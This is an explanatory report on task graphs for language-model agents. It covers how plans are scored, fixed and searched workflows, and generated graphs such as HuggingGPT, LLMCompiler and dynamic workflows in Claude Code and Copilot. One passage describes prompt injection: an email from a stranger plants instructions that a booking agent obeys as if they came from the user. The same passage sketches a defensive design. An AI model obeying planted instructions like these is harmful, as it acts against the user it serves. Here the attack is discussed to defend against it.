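# Task graphs for language-model agents: fixed graphs, generated graphs and how each fails

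## What a task graph is and how plans are scored

A task graph is a plan for carrying out one request, written as a set of steps and the dependencies between them. Each step is a node, and each dependency is a link, drawn as an arrow from the step that produces a result to the step that needs it. Engineers have used such graphs for decades to schedule construction projects and to build software in the right order. They matter again because of language-model agents, in which a large language model (a program trained to produce text) picks and runs tools instead of only answering in words.

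Suppose someone gives a language-model agent a folder of recorded interviews and asks for a summary in French. The agent has to transcribe, summarise and translate, and it cannot summarise an interview before it has the transcript. Three steps don't need a diagram, but when a task has thirty, several of which could run at once, it helps to have the dependencies in a form that a program can read.

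A language model can now write the graph itself from a sentence of ordinary English. This is convenient, but it also causes problems, because the model can describe a step just as fluently whether or not any tool can perform it.

### Planner, executor and operations

An operation is anything the system can execute: a tool, a call to an outside service through its API (the interface one program offers to others), a stored skill, or a subagent (a second agent that takes on part of the work). The operation pool is the set of operations available to a given system. The planner is the model or part of the system that produces the task graph, and the executor carries out the steps. Some systems use one language model for both jobs, but the distinction is still useful because a bad plan and a bad execution need different repairs.

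*Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with all the parts. The user wants a picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a boy in the photo example.jpg, and then a spoken description of the new picture. The pool consists of AI models that developers share on Hugging Face, each with a short description of what it does.

A planner typically works in two stages here. It first breaks the request into steps in plain words: analyse the boy's pose, use the pose to generate a new image, caption that image, turn the caption into audio. It then looks for an operation in the pool to match each step. The correct plan is

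Pose Detection → Pose-to-Image → Image-to-Text → Text-to-Speech

The executor runs Pose Detection on example.jpg and gets the boy's pose. Pose-to-Image draws the new picture from that pose and the words "a girl reading a book". Image-to-Text writes a caption for the picture, and Text-to-Speech reads the caption aloud.

Planners usually write such a plan as structured text. In *HuggingGPT* (2023), an early system in which a language model assigns work to other models, each entry lists the operation's name, an identifying number, the numbers of the steps it depends on, and its arguments. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the plan for a request r as a graph G = (V, E). Each node in V pairs an operation with the wording of the step it should perform, and each link in E represents an order or dependency constraint. A node is one use of an operation, so a plan that translates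 two documents can contain Translation twice.

### The operation graph

An operation graph covers the whole pool. A link from A to B means that B can use A's output, whether or not anybody has asked for the combination. A task graph uses some of these links to handle one request.

Papers name these graphs inconsistently. Wu and colleagues call the map of the pool the "task graph", Hao and colleagues call it the "dependency graph", and *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for this kind of planning, calls it the "tool graph". The survey *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between plan and pool, using the terms "plan as a graph" and "sub-task pool as a graph". The direction of the arrows also varies, even within *TaskBench*. Its formal definition puts the dependent tool first in each pair,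 but its diagrams point the arrow from the tool that produces an output to the tool that uses it, as most people would.

How does anyone know which links belong on the map? Hao and colleagues give the usual test. Let out(A) be the set of data types that A produces and in(B) the set of types that B accepts. A link from A to B is allowed only if

out(A) ∩ in(B) ≠ ∅

that is, if the two sets share at least one type. Image-to-Text produces text and Text-to-Speech accepts text, so that link is fine. Hao and colleagues also grade the fit, by dividing the number of shared types by the number of types that B accepts. If a pose counts as a type of its own, Pose Detection supplies one of the two inputs of Pose-to-Image and the link scores 1/2. The other input, the text, comes straight from the user.

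They rightly describe the test as a minimal requirement. Its result depends on how finely the types are divided. If Pose-to-Image is deleted from the pose plan, Pose Detection feeds Image-to-Text directly. The test rejects this link if a pose is its own type. But HuggingGPT's format passes the detected pose in an image slot, and if a pose counts as an image, the link passes. The user then hears a description of a stick figure instead of the image that Pose-to-Image would have generated.

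The maps also differ in how many orderings they rule out. Shen and colleagues built three. Their Hugging Face map has 23 operations and 225 links, a bit under half of the possible ordered pairs, and their multimedia map has 40 operations and 449 links, under a third. Both follow the type rule. The third map covers 40 "Daily Life" services, such as web search and shopping, and a link on it means only that one service may come after another. It has all 1,560 possible links (40 × 39), so it cannot be used to show that an ordering is wrong. At the other extreme, Wu and colleagues mapped a pool of 260 operations by linking those that followed one another in the dataset's own plans. A missing link on that map may mean only that no plan in the dataset used the pair.

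### Why a plan has no cycles, and how to read an order from it

A link from A to B means that B has to wait for A. If a path of links also led from B back to A, each would have to wait for the other and neither could start. So a task graph normally has no cycles, which makes it a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. An operation graph can have cycles because its links only show which operations could follow which. For example, Text-to-Image and Image-to-Text link to each other because each can take the other's output as input.

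Repetition is awkward to represent, but it does not require a cycle in the graph. If an agent writes code, then tests and fixes it until the tests pass, a designer can put the loop in the executor, with a limit on the number of rounds, or unroll it into separate nodes (test, fix, test again), several of which can use the same operation.

To find an order of execution for a task graph, an agent can run a step with no incoming links, remove that step and its outgoing links, and repeat until no steps remain. The result is called a topological order. If steps remain but all of them have incoming links, the graph contains a cycle and no such order exists.

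The pose plan is a simple chain and allows exactly one order. If the user also wants the girl cut out from the background, the plan needs Image Segmentation, another operation in the Hugging Face pool. Image Segmentation needs only the new picture, so it can run before the caption, between the caption and the speech, after both, or at the same time as either on a second machine. The graph shows that all of these are correct, whereas a numbered list of steps would suggest that only one is.

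Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, treat knowing which steps can run at once and which must wait as a main reason for writing dependencies down. When diagnosing a software fault, for example, reading the logs, reproducing the failure and inspecting the code can all happen at the same time, but the repair has to wait for their results. A single agent working in a loop tends to do everything one step after another, and a wrong result from an early step then carries into later ones, where it is hard to trace.

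### Scoring a plan against a reference

Researchers usually score a plan by comparing it with a reference plan, one that the makers of the benchmark hold to be correct. Let P be the set of operations in the planner's plan and R the set in the reference. Then

precision = |P ∩ R| / |P|

recall = |P ∩ R| / |R|

node F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|)

Precision is the share of planned operations that are needed, and recall is the share of needed operations that are in the plan. F1 combines the two and is low when either is low. A planner that answered the pose request by listing 23 operations, including the four needed, would have perfect recall but a precision of 4/23, giving a node F1 of about 0.30.

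Link F1 uses the same formulas, with sets of links in place of sets of operations. A planned link counts as a match only if both of its ends match, in the right direction. Order plays no part in node F1 and matters a great deal in link F1. The four correct operations of the pose plan, joined in reverse, would get a node F1 of 1 and a link F1 of 0. (A plan with one step has no links, and link F1 does not apply to it.)

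Exact-match accuracy is harsher. It is the share of requests for which the whole plan, operations and links together, equals the reference:

exact-match accuracy = requests with a perfectly matching plan / all requests

It falls quickly as plans get longer, for reasons of plain arithmetic. If a planner got each operation right nine times in ten, independently, it would get all of them right in about 66% of four-step plans and 43% of eight-step plans. Shen and colleagues found a steeper fall than that for OpenAI's GPT-4: 96% on requests that needed one operation, 54% on those that needed four, and 25% on those that needed eight. (Only 60 requests were that long, so the last figure is rough.)

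Not every paper uses "accuracy" this way. Wu and colleagues count a plan as accurate if its set of operations matches the reference set, even if the links differ. Under that rule, the reversed pose plan would count as accurate.

Two further measures, which Wu and colleagues use to diagnose failing planners, need no reference plan. The comparison is with the pool and its map:

node hallucination ratio = planned steps whose operation is not in the pool / all planned steps

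edge hallucination ratio = planned links that are not in the operation graph / all planned links

"Hallucination" means that a model confidently invents something that does not exist. A working system could compute these hallucination ratios for a live request before running anything, because they need only the pool and the map. It could not compute F1, which requires the right answer, because a real user does not supply one.

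### Two faulty plans

Now suppose a planner answers the pose request with Text-to-Image in place of Pose-to-Image:

Pose Detection → Text-to-Image → Image-to-Text → Text-to-Speech

Three of the four operations match the reference, so precision, recall and node F1 are all 0.75. Only the last of the three links, from the caption to the speech, matches, so link F1 is 1/3, or 0.33. Every operation exists, so the node hallucination ratio is 0. But the link from Pose Detection to Text-to-Image is impossible, because Text-to-Image accepts only text in Shen and colleagues' list of the Hugging Face tools. One of the three links is therefore missing from the operation graph.

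This is an incoherent route, meaning a sequence of steps that do not fit together because a link is impossible, a needed step is missing or the order is wrong. At run time, a strict executor would stop with an error when the pose arrived. A lenient one might drop the pose without warning and give Text-to-Image only the words "a girl reading a book". The system would then produce a good picture of a girl reading in some other pose and describe it aloud, and the user would notice the mistake only by comparing the picture with the photo.

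Suppose instead that the planner writes

Pose Detection → Transfer the pose → Image-to-Text → Text-to-Speech

"Transfer the pose" is a sensible description of what has to happen, but it is an invented step, one that matches no name in the pool and that no available operation can carry out. The planner has in effect copied its own plain-language step into the plan without doing the second stage, matching. The executor runs Pose Detection and then finds no next operation to run.

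The F1 scores are still 0.75 for operations and 0.33 for links, since three operations and one link match. The hallucination ratios change to one in four for nodes and two in three for links, because one operation is invented and any link to or from it is also missing from the map.

A third variant shows another weakness of the scores. It replaces Image-to-Text with Visual Question Answering, a Hugging Face operation that takes an image and a question and returns an answer, and supplies the question "What is in this picture?" The user would probably be satisfied with the result, but node F1 is 0.75 and link F1 is 0.33.

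| Plan for the pose request | Node F1 | Link F1 | Exact match | Invented steps | Impossible links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Text-to-Image replaces Pose-to-Image | 0.75 | 0.33 | no | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| "Transfer the pose" replaces Pose-to-Image | 0.75 | 0.33 | no | 1 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Visual Question Answering replaces Image-to-Text | 0.75 | 0.33 | no | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

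A plan that cannot run, a plan that may run but do the wrong thing, and a plan that would probably work can all get the same F1 score, because F1 measures how far a plan is from one particular answer. F1 is useful for ranking planners over thousands of requests, where these misleading scores should partly average out, but much less useful for finding out what went wrong with a given plan.

The two faults also need different checks. Anyone with a list of the pool can find an invented step by looking up its name. Finding an incoherent route requires knowing how operations connect, and a map of types will catch only some of the cases. The stick-figure plan from earlier has no invented steps and, if a pose counts as an image, no impossible links. Its node F1 is fairly high, at 0.86. On the Daily Life pool, where every pair of different services has a link, the edge hallucination ratio can detect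 almost nothing except invented steps.

Reference plans can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues made theirs by sampling a piece of the operation graph, having GPT-4 write a user request that the piece would satisfy, and filtering the results with automatic checks and human reviewers. When their labelling team examined 148 random samples, it found errors in 18, about 12%. Some requests lacked necessary details or were impossible to carry out, and some plans had wrong arguments or dependencies, so a planner can lose marks for a correct plan. Scoring also doesn't involve running the plans. For the Daily Life pool, Shen and colleagues wrote only the documentation of the 40 services, not the services themselves. A high node F1 there means that the planner picked the expected names from a list. They score its choice of arguments separately.

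### Four positions

Designers disagree about who should draw the task graph, and when. In a fixed graph, a person or an automatic search chooses the steps before any request arrives, and every request follows them. The graph contains invented steps only if its designer put them there, but the designer has to foresee the kind of request. A designer is unlikely to have prepared a graph for copying a boy's pose onto a girl with a book and reading a caption aloud.

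Another option is to have the model generate a new graph for each request. This handles unforeseen requests but introduces both of the faults above. Liu and colleagues argue that it is difficult to ensure that the system can execute every node of a freely written plan. They favour a more constrained version, in which the planner builds its graph from a pool of operations known to exist. This is grounded planning, where the planner is either told which operations are in the pool or restricted to them.

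The last option is for the agent to plan while working. It leaves the graph unfinished, runs a step or two, and then extends or changes the rest based on the results, which is called replanning. For the pose request, it could run Pose Detection first, find two boys in example.jpg, and ask which one the user meant before drawing anything.

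## The case for fixing the graph in advance

A fixed graph is usually an ordinary program. A developer who expects many folders of interviews like the earlier one can write the steps once: transcribe the recording, summarise the transcript, translate the summary into French. Each step has a name, an expected input and an expected output, and the code sets the order. If the transcript comes back empty, the program stops and reports a bad recording. If the summary runs over 300 words, the program asks for a shorter one, at most twice, then hands the interview to a person if the summary is still too long. A branch skips the translation if the interview was already in French.

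A language model does the summarising, and perhaps the other two jobs, but the program calls it only inside those steps. The model gets a transcript and returns a summary. Its output may also decide a branch, for example when it labels the language of the interview, but the model can only choose between paths the developer has written. It cannot add a step or use a tool that the developer left out.

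### Workflows and agents

Such a program is commonly called a workflow. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang defined the term in December 2024 in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide based on the AI company's work with its customers. In a workflow, language models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths". In an agent, the model decides what to do next and which tools to use. Schluntz and Zhang call both "agentic systems", while many other writers call both "agents".

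Most of their workflow patterns are small fixed graphs. One is a chain of model calls with a "gate" between them, which is code that checks an intermediate result before the next call. Another is routing, which classifies a request and sends it down one of several prepared paths. A third is a loop in which one call writes an answer and another criticises it. Their workflows also include a pattern in which a central model breaks up each task as it arrives and delegates the parts. In that pattern the code fixes how the models are arranged, but the steps depend on the request, so by this report's definitions the task graph is generated.

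Anthropic advises starting with the simplest thing that works, often a single model call. Workflows suit well-defined tasks that need predictable results, while agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps and the user is willing to trust the model's decisions.

MetaGPT, which Hong and colleagues published in 2023, is an early example of a workflow. It gave language models the roles of a small software company. A product manager wrote the requirements, an architect the design and an engineer the code, which a tester then checked, always in that order. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBank*, class it with hand-designed workflows. They object to all such workflows because the number of possible arrangements grows too quickly with the size of the system for hand design to keep up.

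### Testing, cost and finding the fault

People who favour fixed graphs mostly give three reasons. The first is that developers can test every path. The interview program has eight: one for the empty transcript, one that ends with a person after three overlong summaries, and six that end in a finished summary, after one, two or three attempts, with or without translation. An agent that may pick any of twenty tools at each of ten steps could call them in 20^10, or about ten trillion, different sequences. The model can still write a wrong summary on a tested path, but the developer knows exactly what the program will ask it to do, and can collect bad summaries and improve the summary prompt.

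A fixed graph also makes costs predictable. The interview program makes at most five model calls per recording, even if a model does all three jobs. A competition mathematics workflow in *FlowBank* asks for three solutions using differently worded prompts, then makes a fourth call to pick the most consistent answer. It makes four calls even on easy questions, so its cost is predictable but not necessarily low. Anthropic warns developers to expect higher costs and compounding errors with agents.

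The remaining reason is that when a gate rejects a result, the developer knows which step produced it. Without a fixed graph, finding the cause of a failure can be slow. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) asked six people to work out why a web agent, which operates websites by looking at the screen and clicking, had failed at three tasks. Each person spent about fifteen minutes on the diagnosis, pausing and replaying screen recordings, and some were still unsure of the cause.

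### Engineering a workflow once and sharing it

Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google, make the most ambitious version of the case in *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*. They argue that an agent which plans and acts within seconds gives its user an untested prototype. Ordinary software that moved money or sent email would first go through design, testing, security review and a staged release. They hold that robustness comes from that process, and that no model, however capable, can replace it in that time.

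One example is the request "Book the Airbnb hotel that Bob recommended in his recent email." An agent with access to the inbox may pick the wrong Bob or the wrong dates. A stranger's email may also contain planted instructions that the model obeys as if they came from the user, an attack known as prompt injection. A quick defence is to have a model write a short script for this one request that searches for emails from Bob that mention Airbnb, extracts the listing and the dates, and makes the booking. The script can't go on to delete files, but nobody has tested it, and it still works only if the email it finds is from the right Bob.

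A team with time to think might drop the search altogether. In the design that Geambasu and colleagues sketch, a model checks whether each incoming email recommends a place to stay and, if so, extracts the place, the dates and the link. If the link leads to a trusted booking site, the email program shows a button beside the message, and the booking code runs only when the user clicks it. A malicious email that fools the model can then do little more than produce a misplaced button. They say a planner working in seconds would never have considered this design, though they don't insist it is the right one, since users might hate a mailbox full of buttons.

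Such care is too expensive for one request, so they propose a shared store. A team of coding agents, with human reviewers where needed, engineers a general workflow the first time somebody needs it, and every later user reuses it. The same workflow could book a hotel that Alice recommended over WhatsApp. If engineering costs C and each run costs r, the cost per request after n requests is

C / n + r

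The argument depends on n being large. Geambasu and colleagues compare the store to caching, which works in computer systems because requests repeat far more than they seem to. They offer both this comparison and their claim that the engineered workflows would be more reliable as hypotheses, and they report no experiments on either.

### ReUseIt: workflows built from an agent's own attempts

*ReUseIt* reports measurements. Liu, Sra and colleagues started from small mistakes that web agents make, such as pressing the "+" next to "children" to add adults to a hotel booking. Their system does practice runs of a task before it writes the workflow.

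Suppose the user wants a one-way economy ticket between two cities on a certain website. The system has a language model write three variations of the task: one with other details (such as a different city or date), one in another category (a return ticket) and one on another website. The web agent then attempts the original and each variation five times. The system takes the main steps, in order, from the successful runs. It identifies what went wrong in the failed runs and turns each problem into a check before or after the step, for example that a text field shows exactly the value the user specified. It then finds fallback actions in the successful runs, namely the actions that worked at the steps where other runs failed. The paper calls these checks and fallback actions execution guards.

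When the agent later follows the workflow, the system takes a screenshot at each check and asks a model whether the condition holds. If the answer is no, the agent repeats the step up to three times, following the fallback actions. If that fails too, the system tells the user where and why the agent is stuck, and writes the user's advice into the workflow for next time.

Liu, Sra and colleagues tested this on fifteen website tasks and their variations, with five runs of each:

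| What the web agent had to work with | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| The task only | 24.2% |
| The task and a record of one successful run | 41.4% |
| The task and a high-level plan learned from earlier runs | 48.6% |
| The ReUseIt workflow without its fallback actions | 50.1% |
| The full ReUseIt workflow | 70.1% |

Settling the main steps in advance alone doubled the success rate. Adding checks raised it by only 1.5 points, and adding fallback actions raised it by another 20. The checks helped little on their own because an agent that had to find its own way out of an error tended to repeat it.

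OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each run had succeeded. A person checked 45 of its verdicts and agreed with 35, so the judging was fairly noisy, but hardly enough to produce a gap of 46 points. Results also varied by website, from 90% on three of the tasks to 45% for a search on Forbes. Each workflow was tested only on tasks from its own family, so the 70.1% measures success at repeating a known kind of job.

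In a separate test on six other tasks, the workflows reached 86.5%, which rose only to 87.0% after nine users had the chance to improve them. The same users gave nine pieces of advice to agents with a ReUseIt workflow and seventeen to agents with only the high-level plan, so the guards seem to have replaced much of the help people would otherwise have had to give.

This is only limited evidence for fixed graphs in general, for two reasons. A ReUseIt workflow is looser than the interview program, because its steps and checks are written in plain language and a model still chooses each click. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now far behind the best. Liu, Sra and colleagues expect better agents to need only the major steps laid down.

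### Letting a program search for the graph

An automatic search for a fixed graph tries many candidates on sample problems and keeps the best. The search takes a lot of compute, but it runs only once.

AFlow, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), is the method that most later work starts from. It keeps a growing collection of workflows, each written as code. In every round it does four things, as Yuan and colleagues describe it:

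1. It picks an existing workflow as the parent, usually one that has scored well.
2. A language model writes a revised version, with the record of earlier revisions in front of it.
3. The new workflow runs on a set of training questions and gets a score.
4. The program notes whether the revision beat its parent, for use in later rounds.

Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games, spends most of its effort on the branches that have done well so far.

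Yuan and colleagues compared AFlow with seven hand-designed workflows on five benchmarks of mathematics, code, question answering and reading. All the workflows ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A single plain prompt scored 60.4 on average and the best hand-designed workflow 63.9. AFlow scored 70.4, at about nine times the running cost of the plain prompt. But the hand-designed workflows were general patterns such as debate and voting, which nobody had adapted to these benchmarks, so the result is little evidence of how AFlow would compare with a workflow built by a careful engineer who knows the task.

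AFlow revises a whole workflow at a time, so when the score goes up it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Lu, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *MoFlow*, build the workflow one edit at a time instead. The search starts from an empty graph and has three kinds of edit:

- AddOperator appends one operation from a fixed catalogue and gives it a role, such as "code verifier".
- AddControl wraps an operation in a branch (several parallel attempts, of which the best survives) or in a loop (a set number of rounds of refinement).
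- Terminate closes the workflow.

The catalogue for short programming problems has four operations: Generate, Ensemble, ReviewRevise and TestCode. A search might add Generate, wrap ReviewRevise in a two-round loop, generate a second solution, use Ensemble to choose between the candidates, and stop. At each point a language model proposes up to four next edits and must name operations exactly as the catalogue does. The program rejects illegal edits, such as ending a workflow whose last step produces no answer. It allows at most six steps, or four for repairing real software. The workflow can't contain an invented step because no edit can add one.

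MoFlow runs each completed workflow and records five scores: accuracy, cost, number of calls in sequence, consistency over repeated runs, and robustness to rewording of the question. A half-built workflow can't run, so a small neural network estimates the scores it could lead to. Every point in the search tree stores the set of score combinations reachable from it. A user can then weight each score, for example by giving cost the most weight, and the program looks up the workflow with the highest weighted sum without searching again. For software repair, the available workflows ranged from a single repair step that used 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to a four-step graph that used 194,000.

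Lu and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible trade-offs each method covered. MoFlow averaged 24.0 over six benchmarks, compared with 21.7 for the best of six rivals, even though the rivals got a separate run for each of the eleven sets of weights in the test. A version of MoFlow that searched without running any workflows averaged 24.4.

*FlowBank* keeps several workflows. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the candidates AFlow throws away often solve questions that the winner gets wrong. So they score a set of workflows by its coverage:

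coverage = the average, over all questions, of the best score that any workflow in the set achieves

The search runs for thirty rounds. It rewards plain accuracy for the first seven, then weights each question by 1 / (1 + the number of workflows that already solve it), so a question that three workflows solve counts a quarter as much as one that none solve. The program then looks for the smallest set of workflows that retains 96% of the coverage of all the candidates, and in practice six or fewer are enough. One candidate is a model that writes a new workflow for each question, so the bank may not consist only of fixed graphs.

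For each question, another small neural network predicts how well each workflow in the bank would do and what it would cost, and the program runs the one with the best prediction. FlowBank averaged 73.4 on the five benchmarks, three points above AFlow, and cost about 15% less to run.

### How fixed graphs fail, and the replies

A system with several fixed graphs has to choose one before it starts, and it can choose wrongly. Later steps may not reveal the mistake, since each can run correctly on the wrong path. *FlowBank* scored 69.3 on its mathematics benchmark, but a perfect selector with the same bank of graphs would have scored 83.7. Some of that gap is probably luck, because one of several attempts at a question may be right by chance, and no selector could know which. When the bank was enlarged to all 31 candidates, the actual score fell to 68.1, while perfect selection would have reached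 92.0.

A system that chooses from a bank of fixed workflows can choose the wrong one. One response is to keep the bank small, as Yuan and colleagues do. Even an imperfect choice can be better than having only one workflow. On one set of competition problems, a bank of five workflows scored 67.9 and a single workflow scored 61.1. Anthropic recommends routing only where a model or a simpler classifier can sort the requests accurately. Geambasu and colleagues expect matching to be harder in a large store, where many workflows overlap. They would label each workflow with the conditions it was tested under, and would match on the user's own words before the agent reads any outside text.

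A fixed graph can also break when the interfaces it uses change. Older web automation recorded a person's clicks and replayed them, which works until the site moves a button or adds a pop-up. A service can also retire an API that a workflow calls. ReUseIt's checks and fallback actions handle a good deal of variation between websites, but the checks come from failures in the practice runs, so they may miss a new kind of change. If workflows are kept in a shared store, one repair reaches every user at once, but so does the breakage, and somebody has to notice it.

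That is part of a larger maintenance burden. FlowBank's set of workflows is fixed once built, so a better workflow discovered later isn't added automatically. MoFlow needs a person to write the catalogue of operations for each kind of task. Geambasu and colleagues say a public store of workflows would need to merge duplicates, retest any workflow that someone generalises, and defend against people who plant malicious workflows or disguise them as trusted ones, as already happens with public code libraries. They expect coding agents to do most of this work cheaply, but concede that the agents still need some human supervision and that automated security testing is limited by the attacks it can generate.

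Rebuilding, at least, takes less computation than it used to. ReUseIt needs roughly 15 to 50 minutes of agent time per workflow, and less elapsed time if the runs go in parallel. MoFlow's usual search used between 116 and 597 million tokens per benchmark. The version that only predicts results needed about 3 million, though its predictor had learned from the earlier, larger searches.

The most basic objection is that nobody can foresee every request. One reply is to make each workflow more general, like the one for booking any recommended hotel. Geambasu and colleagues admit that this involves a tradeoff between generality and robustness. A single vetted piece of code is the most robust option but covers the fewest requests, while instructions in plain English cover many requests but guarantee very little. Another reply is to let the agent chain several workflows together, but the engineers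 may never have tested that combination, even though they tested each workflow.

When no workflow in the store fits a request, the system can refuse, ask the user to wait while the coding agents build one, or improvise an answer immediately and have a proper workflow ready for the next person who asks. The last option is the most practical for most users, but the first person to make any new kind of request gets an improvised plan without the testing that was the reason for having a store.

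## The case for letting the model generate the graph

If a model can write a good enough graph on the spot, people whose requests don't fit an existing workflow can get an answer right away, and developers don't have to guess what people will ask for. The graph's quality depends a lot on how the model writes it, and the method has changed considerably since 2023.

### HuggingGPT fills in a form

*HuggingGPT* handles a request in four stages. ChatGPT plans the steps, then picks an AI model for each one. The program runs the chosen models, and ChatGPT writes an answer from their results.

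In the planning stage, ChatGPT gets a list of the task types it may use, a form to fill in for each step, and a few worked examples. Its instructions are to choose only from the list and to return an empty plan if it can't make sense of the request.

Many of the inputs don't exist yet when ChatGPT fills in the form. In the pose request, Pose-to-Image needs a picture of the pose, which Pose Detection has not produced. So ChatGPT writes a placeholder tag with the number of the step that will supply the picture. Once Pose Detection finishes, the program replaces the tag with the file and starts Pose-to-Image.

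The program runs independent steps in parallel. In one worked example, the user asks what animal is in a photo and what it is doing. The plan has four independent steps: caption the photo, classify it, detect the objects in it, and put the question "what's the animal doing?" to a question-answering model. Two steps would probably have been enough, but running four hardly adds to the user's wait.

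The plan lists only task types, such as Pose Detection, and Hugging Face may have many models of each type. For each step, the program collects models of the right type, ranks them by downloads, and shows ChatGPT descriptions of the top few. ChatGPT then chooses one. Shen and colleagues shortened the list this way because descriptions of all the relevant models would not fit in one prompt.

### LLMCompiler starts each call when its inputs exist

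LLMCompiler, which Sehoon Kim and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published later in 2023, is mainly about speed. It is an alternative to the usual agent loop, in which a model chooses one tool call, reads the result, and then chooses the next.

LLMCompiler's planner writes all the calls in one go and numbers them. Wherever a call needs an earlier result, the planner writes a dollar sign and that call's number. For the question "Which has the longest coastline: Norway, Kenya or Peru?", the plan could look like this:

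```
1. search("coastline of Norway")
2. search("coastline of Kenya")
3. search("coastline of Peru")
4. compare($1, $2, $3)
```

A scheduler reads the list and starts each call as soon as its inputs exist. The three searches contain no placeholders, so they can run at the same time. When all three finish, the scheduler puts their results in place of `$1`, `$2` and `$3` and starts the comparison. It can also start the search for Norway while the planner is still generating the one for Peru.

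The placeholders also record dependencies. A HuggingGPT plan lists dependencies in one slot and placeholders in another, so the planner can make the two disagree. In LLMCompiler the placeholder itself specifies the dependency, so this mismatch is impossible, though the planner can still put the wrong number in a placeholder.

Kim and colleagues found that LLMCompiler was up to 3.7 times faster and up to 6.7 times cheaper than ReAct, the standard step-by-step loop, with accuracy up to about 9% better. These are the best results from several tests. Much of the cost saving comes from calling the model less often, since a model in a loop has to process the growing history again before each choice. A request whose steps form a single chain would gain much less speed.

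### What parallel work saves

If an agent runs its steps one after another, the total time is the sum of their times:

time one by one = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

If it runs them in parallel, it still can't finish before the slowest chain of dependent steps does:

time in parallel ≥ the largest total time along any chain of dependent steps

Suppose each of the three searches takes two seconds and the comparison takes one. If the searches run one by one, the request takes 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 seconds. If they run in parallel, each chain consists of one search and the comparison, so the request takes 2 + 1 = 3 seconds. With ten searches, the request would take 21 seconds one by one and 3 seconds in parallel, including the comparison.

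Counting the model's own time widens the gap. If a step-by-step agent needs one second to choose each of the four calls, its total rises from 7 seconds to 11. If a planner writes the whole list in two seconds, the graph's total rises from 3 seconds to 5, or a bit less if the searches start while the planner is still writing.

One slow step can eliminate most of the time saved by running steps in parallel. If the search for Peru takes 10 seconds, the parallel version takes 11, and the results of the other two searches go unused for eight of those seconds. The pose plan saves no time because it is a single chain.

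The total time also can't be less than the sum of the step times divided by p, the maximum number of steps that can run at once. If only two searches can run at once, the coastline request takes 5 seconds.

### Dynamic workflows: the plan as a program

The planners in HuggingGPT and LLMCompiler write out every step. This works badly for a request such as "check every file in this project for missing login checks", because the planner doesn't yet have a count of the files.

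In May 2026 Anthropic released a feature for its coding agent, Claude Code, that avoids the problem. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the model, Claude, writes a short program that starts subagents and combines their results. A separate runtime then executes the program in the background.

The name "dynamic workflow" is confusing because Anthropic's 2024 guide used "workflow" for code paths that a developer had set in advance. In a dynamic workflow, the model writes the code path after reading the request, but the path is just as definite.

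The script has only a few functions for running subagents. According to the feature's documentation, Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, `agent()` starts one subagent, `pipeline()` starts one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` runs a set of subagents together and waits for all of them. The rest of the script is ordinary JavaScript.

A sample script in the documentation does the login check. It first has a subagent list the files in a fixed format that the script can read. It then starts one subagent per file to look for missing checks, and returns what they found. With 40 files the run uses 41 subagents, and with 300 files it uses 301. The script specifies how to build the task graph, but the whole graph exists only once the run is under way.

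A script can also loop. For example, it can run a program that checks code for errors, have subagents fix the errors, and repeat until the check passes or two rounds in a row make no progress. A HuggingGPT plan can't include such a loop because it lists each step once.

The subagents' results stay in the script's variables. If 300 subagents each write a page, the script can pass the pages to one more subagent that merges them into a list, and only that list enters Claude's conversation with the user. An agent that delegates turn by turn has to read every page itself.

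Anthropic documents these limits:

| What the runtime limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Subagents running at once | 16 by default; the user can set 1 to 256 |
| Subagents in one run | 1,000 |
| Items in one `parallel()` or `pipeline()` call | 4,096; a longer list causes an error |
| Restarts of a subagent that stalls | 5 |
| Input from the user during a run | None, apart from permission prompts |
| Files and system commands | The script has no direct access; its subagents do |

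The limit of 16 subagents at once matters most for speed. Suppose a project has 500 files to convert to another programming language, and a subagent needs four minutes for each. Converting them one by one takes over 33 hours, while converting 16 at a time takes 32 rounds, or a little over two hours. The longest dependent chain takes only four minutes, so without the limit the whole job could take about that long.

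If each of the 500 conversions gets its own reviewer and one more subagent lists the files, the run needs 1,001 subagents, one over the limit of 1,000. But by default Claude Code advises Claude to aim for fewer than ten subagents (fewer than five on the cheaper Pro plan), so most runs should be far smaller. Claude can use more if the request calls for it.

A drawback of writing the plan as a program is that the runtime doesn't have a list of which steps depend on which. If a script starts subagents A, B, C and D in that order and B fails, relaunching the run reuses A's result but repeats B, C and D, even if C and D had finished and had nothing to do with B. A scheduler with an explicit graph could repeat only B and the steps that used its result. An explicit graph is also easier for another program to check before anything runs.

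### GitHub's version

GitHub, which hosts code and sells the coding assistant Copilot, followed on October 1, 2026. In GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026), a dynamic workflow is again a program that combines automated steps with agents' work, in sequence or in parallel. Either the user or Copilot can write it. GitHub suggests, for example, using one to investigate a service failure. The program collects the logs, a separate agent analyses each system, and the program combines their findings into a timeline and a report on the cause.

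GitHub contrasts dynamic workflows, in which code coordinates the subagents, with its existing `/fleet` command, in which Copilot delegates work to subagents and coordinates them itself. The workflow program can also ask the user a question, if the user's software supports that, or stop at a checkpoint until the user has reviewed the results. In Claude Code, users who want to approve each stage must run the stages as separate workflows.

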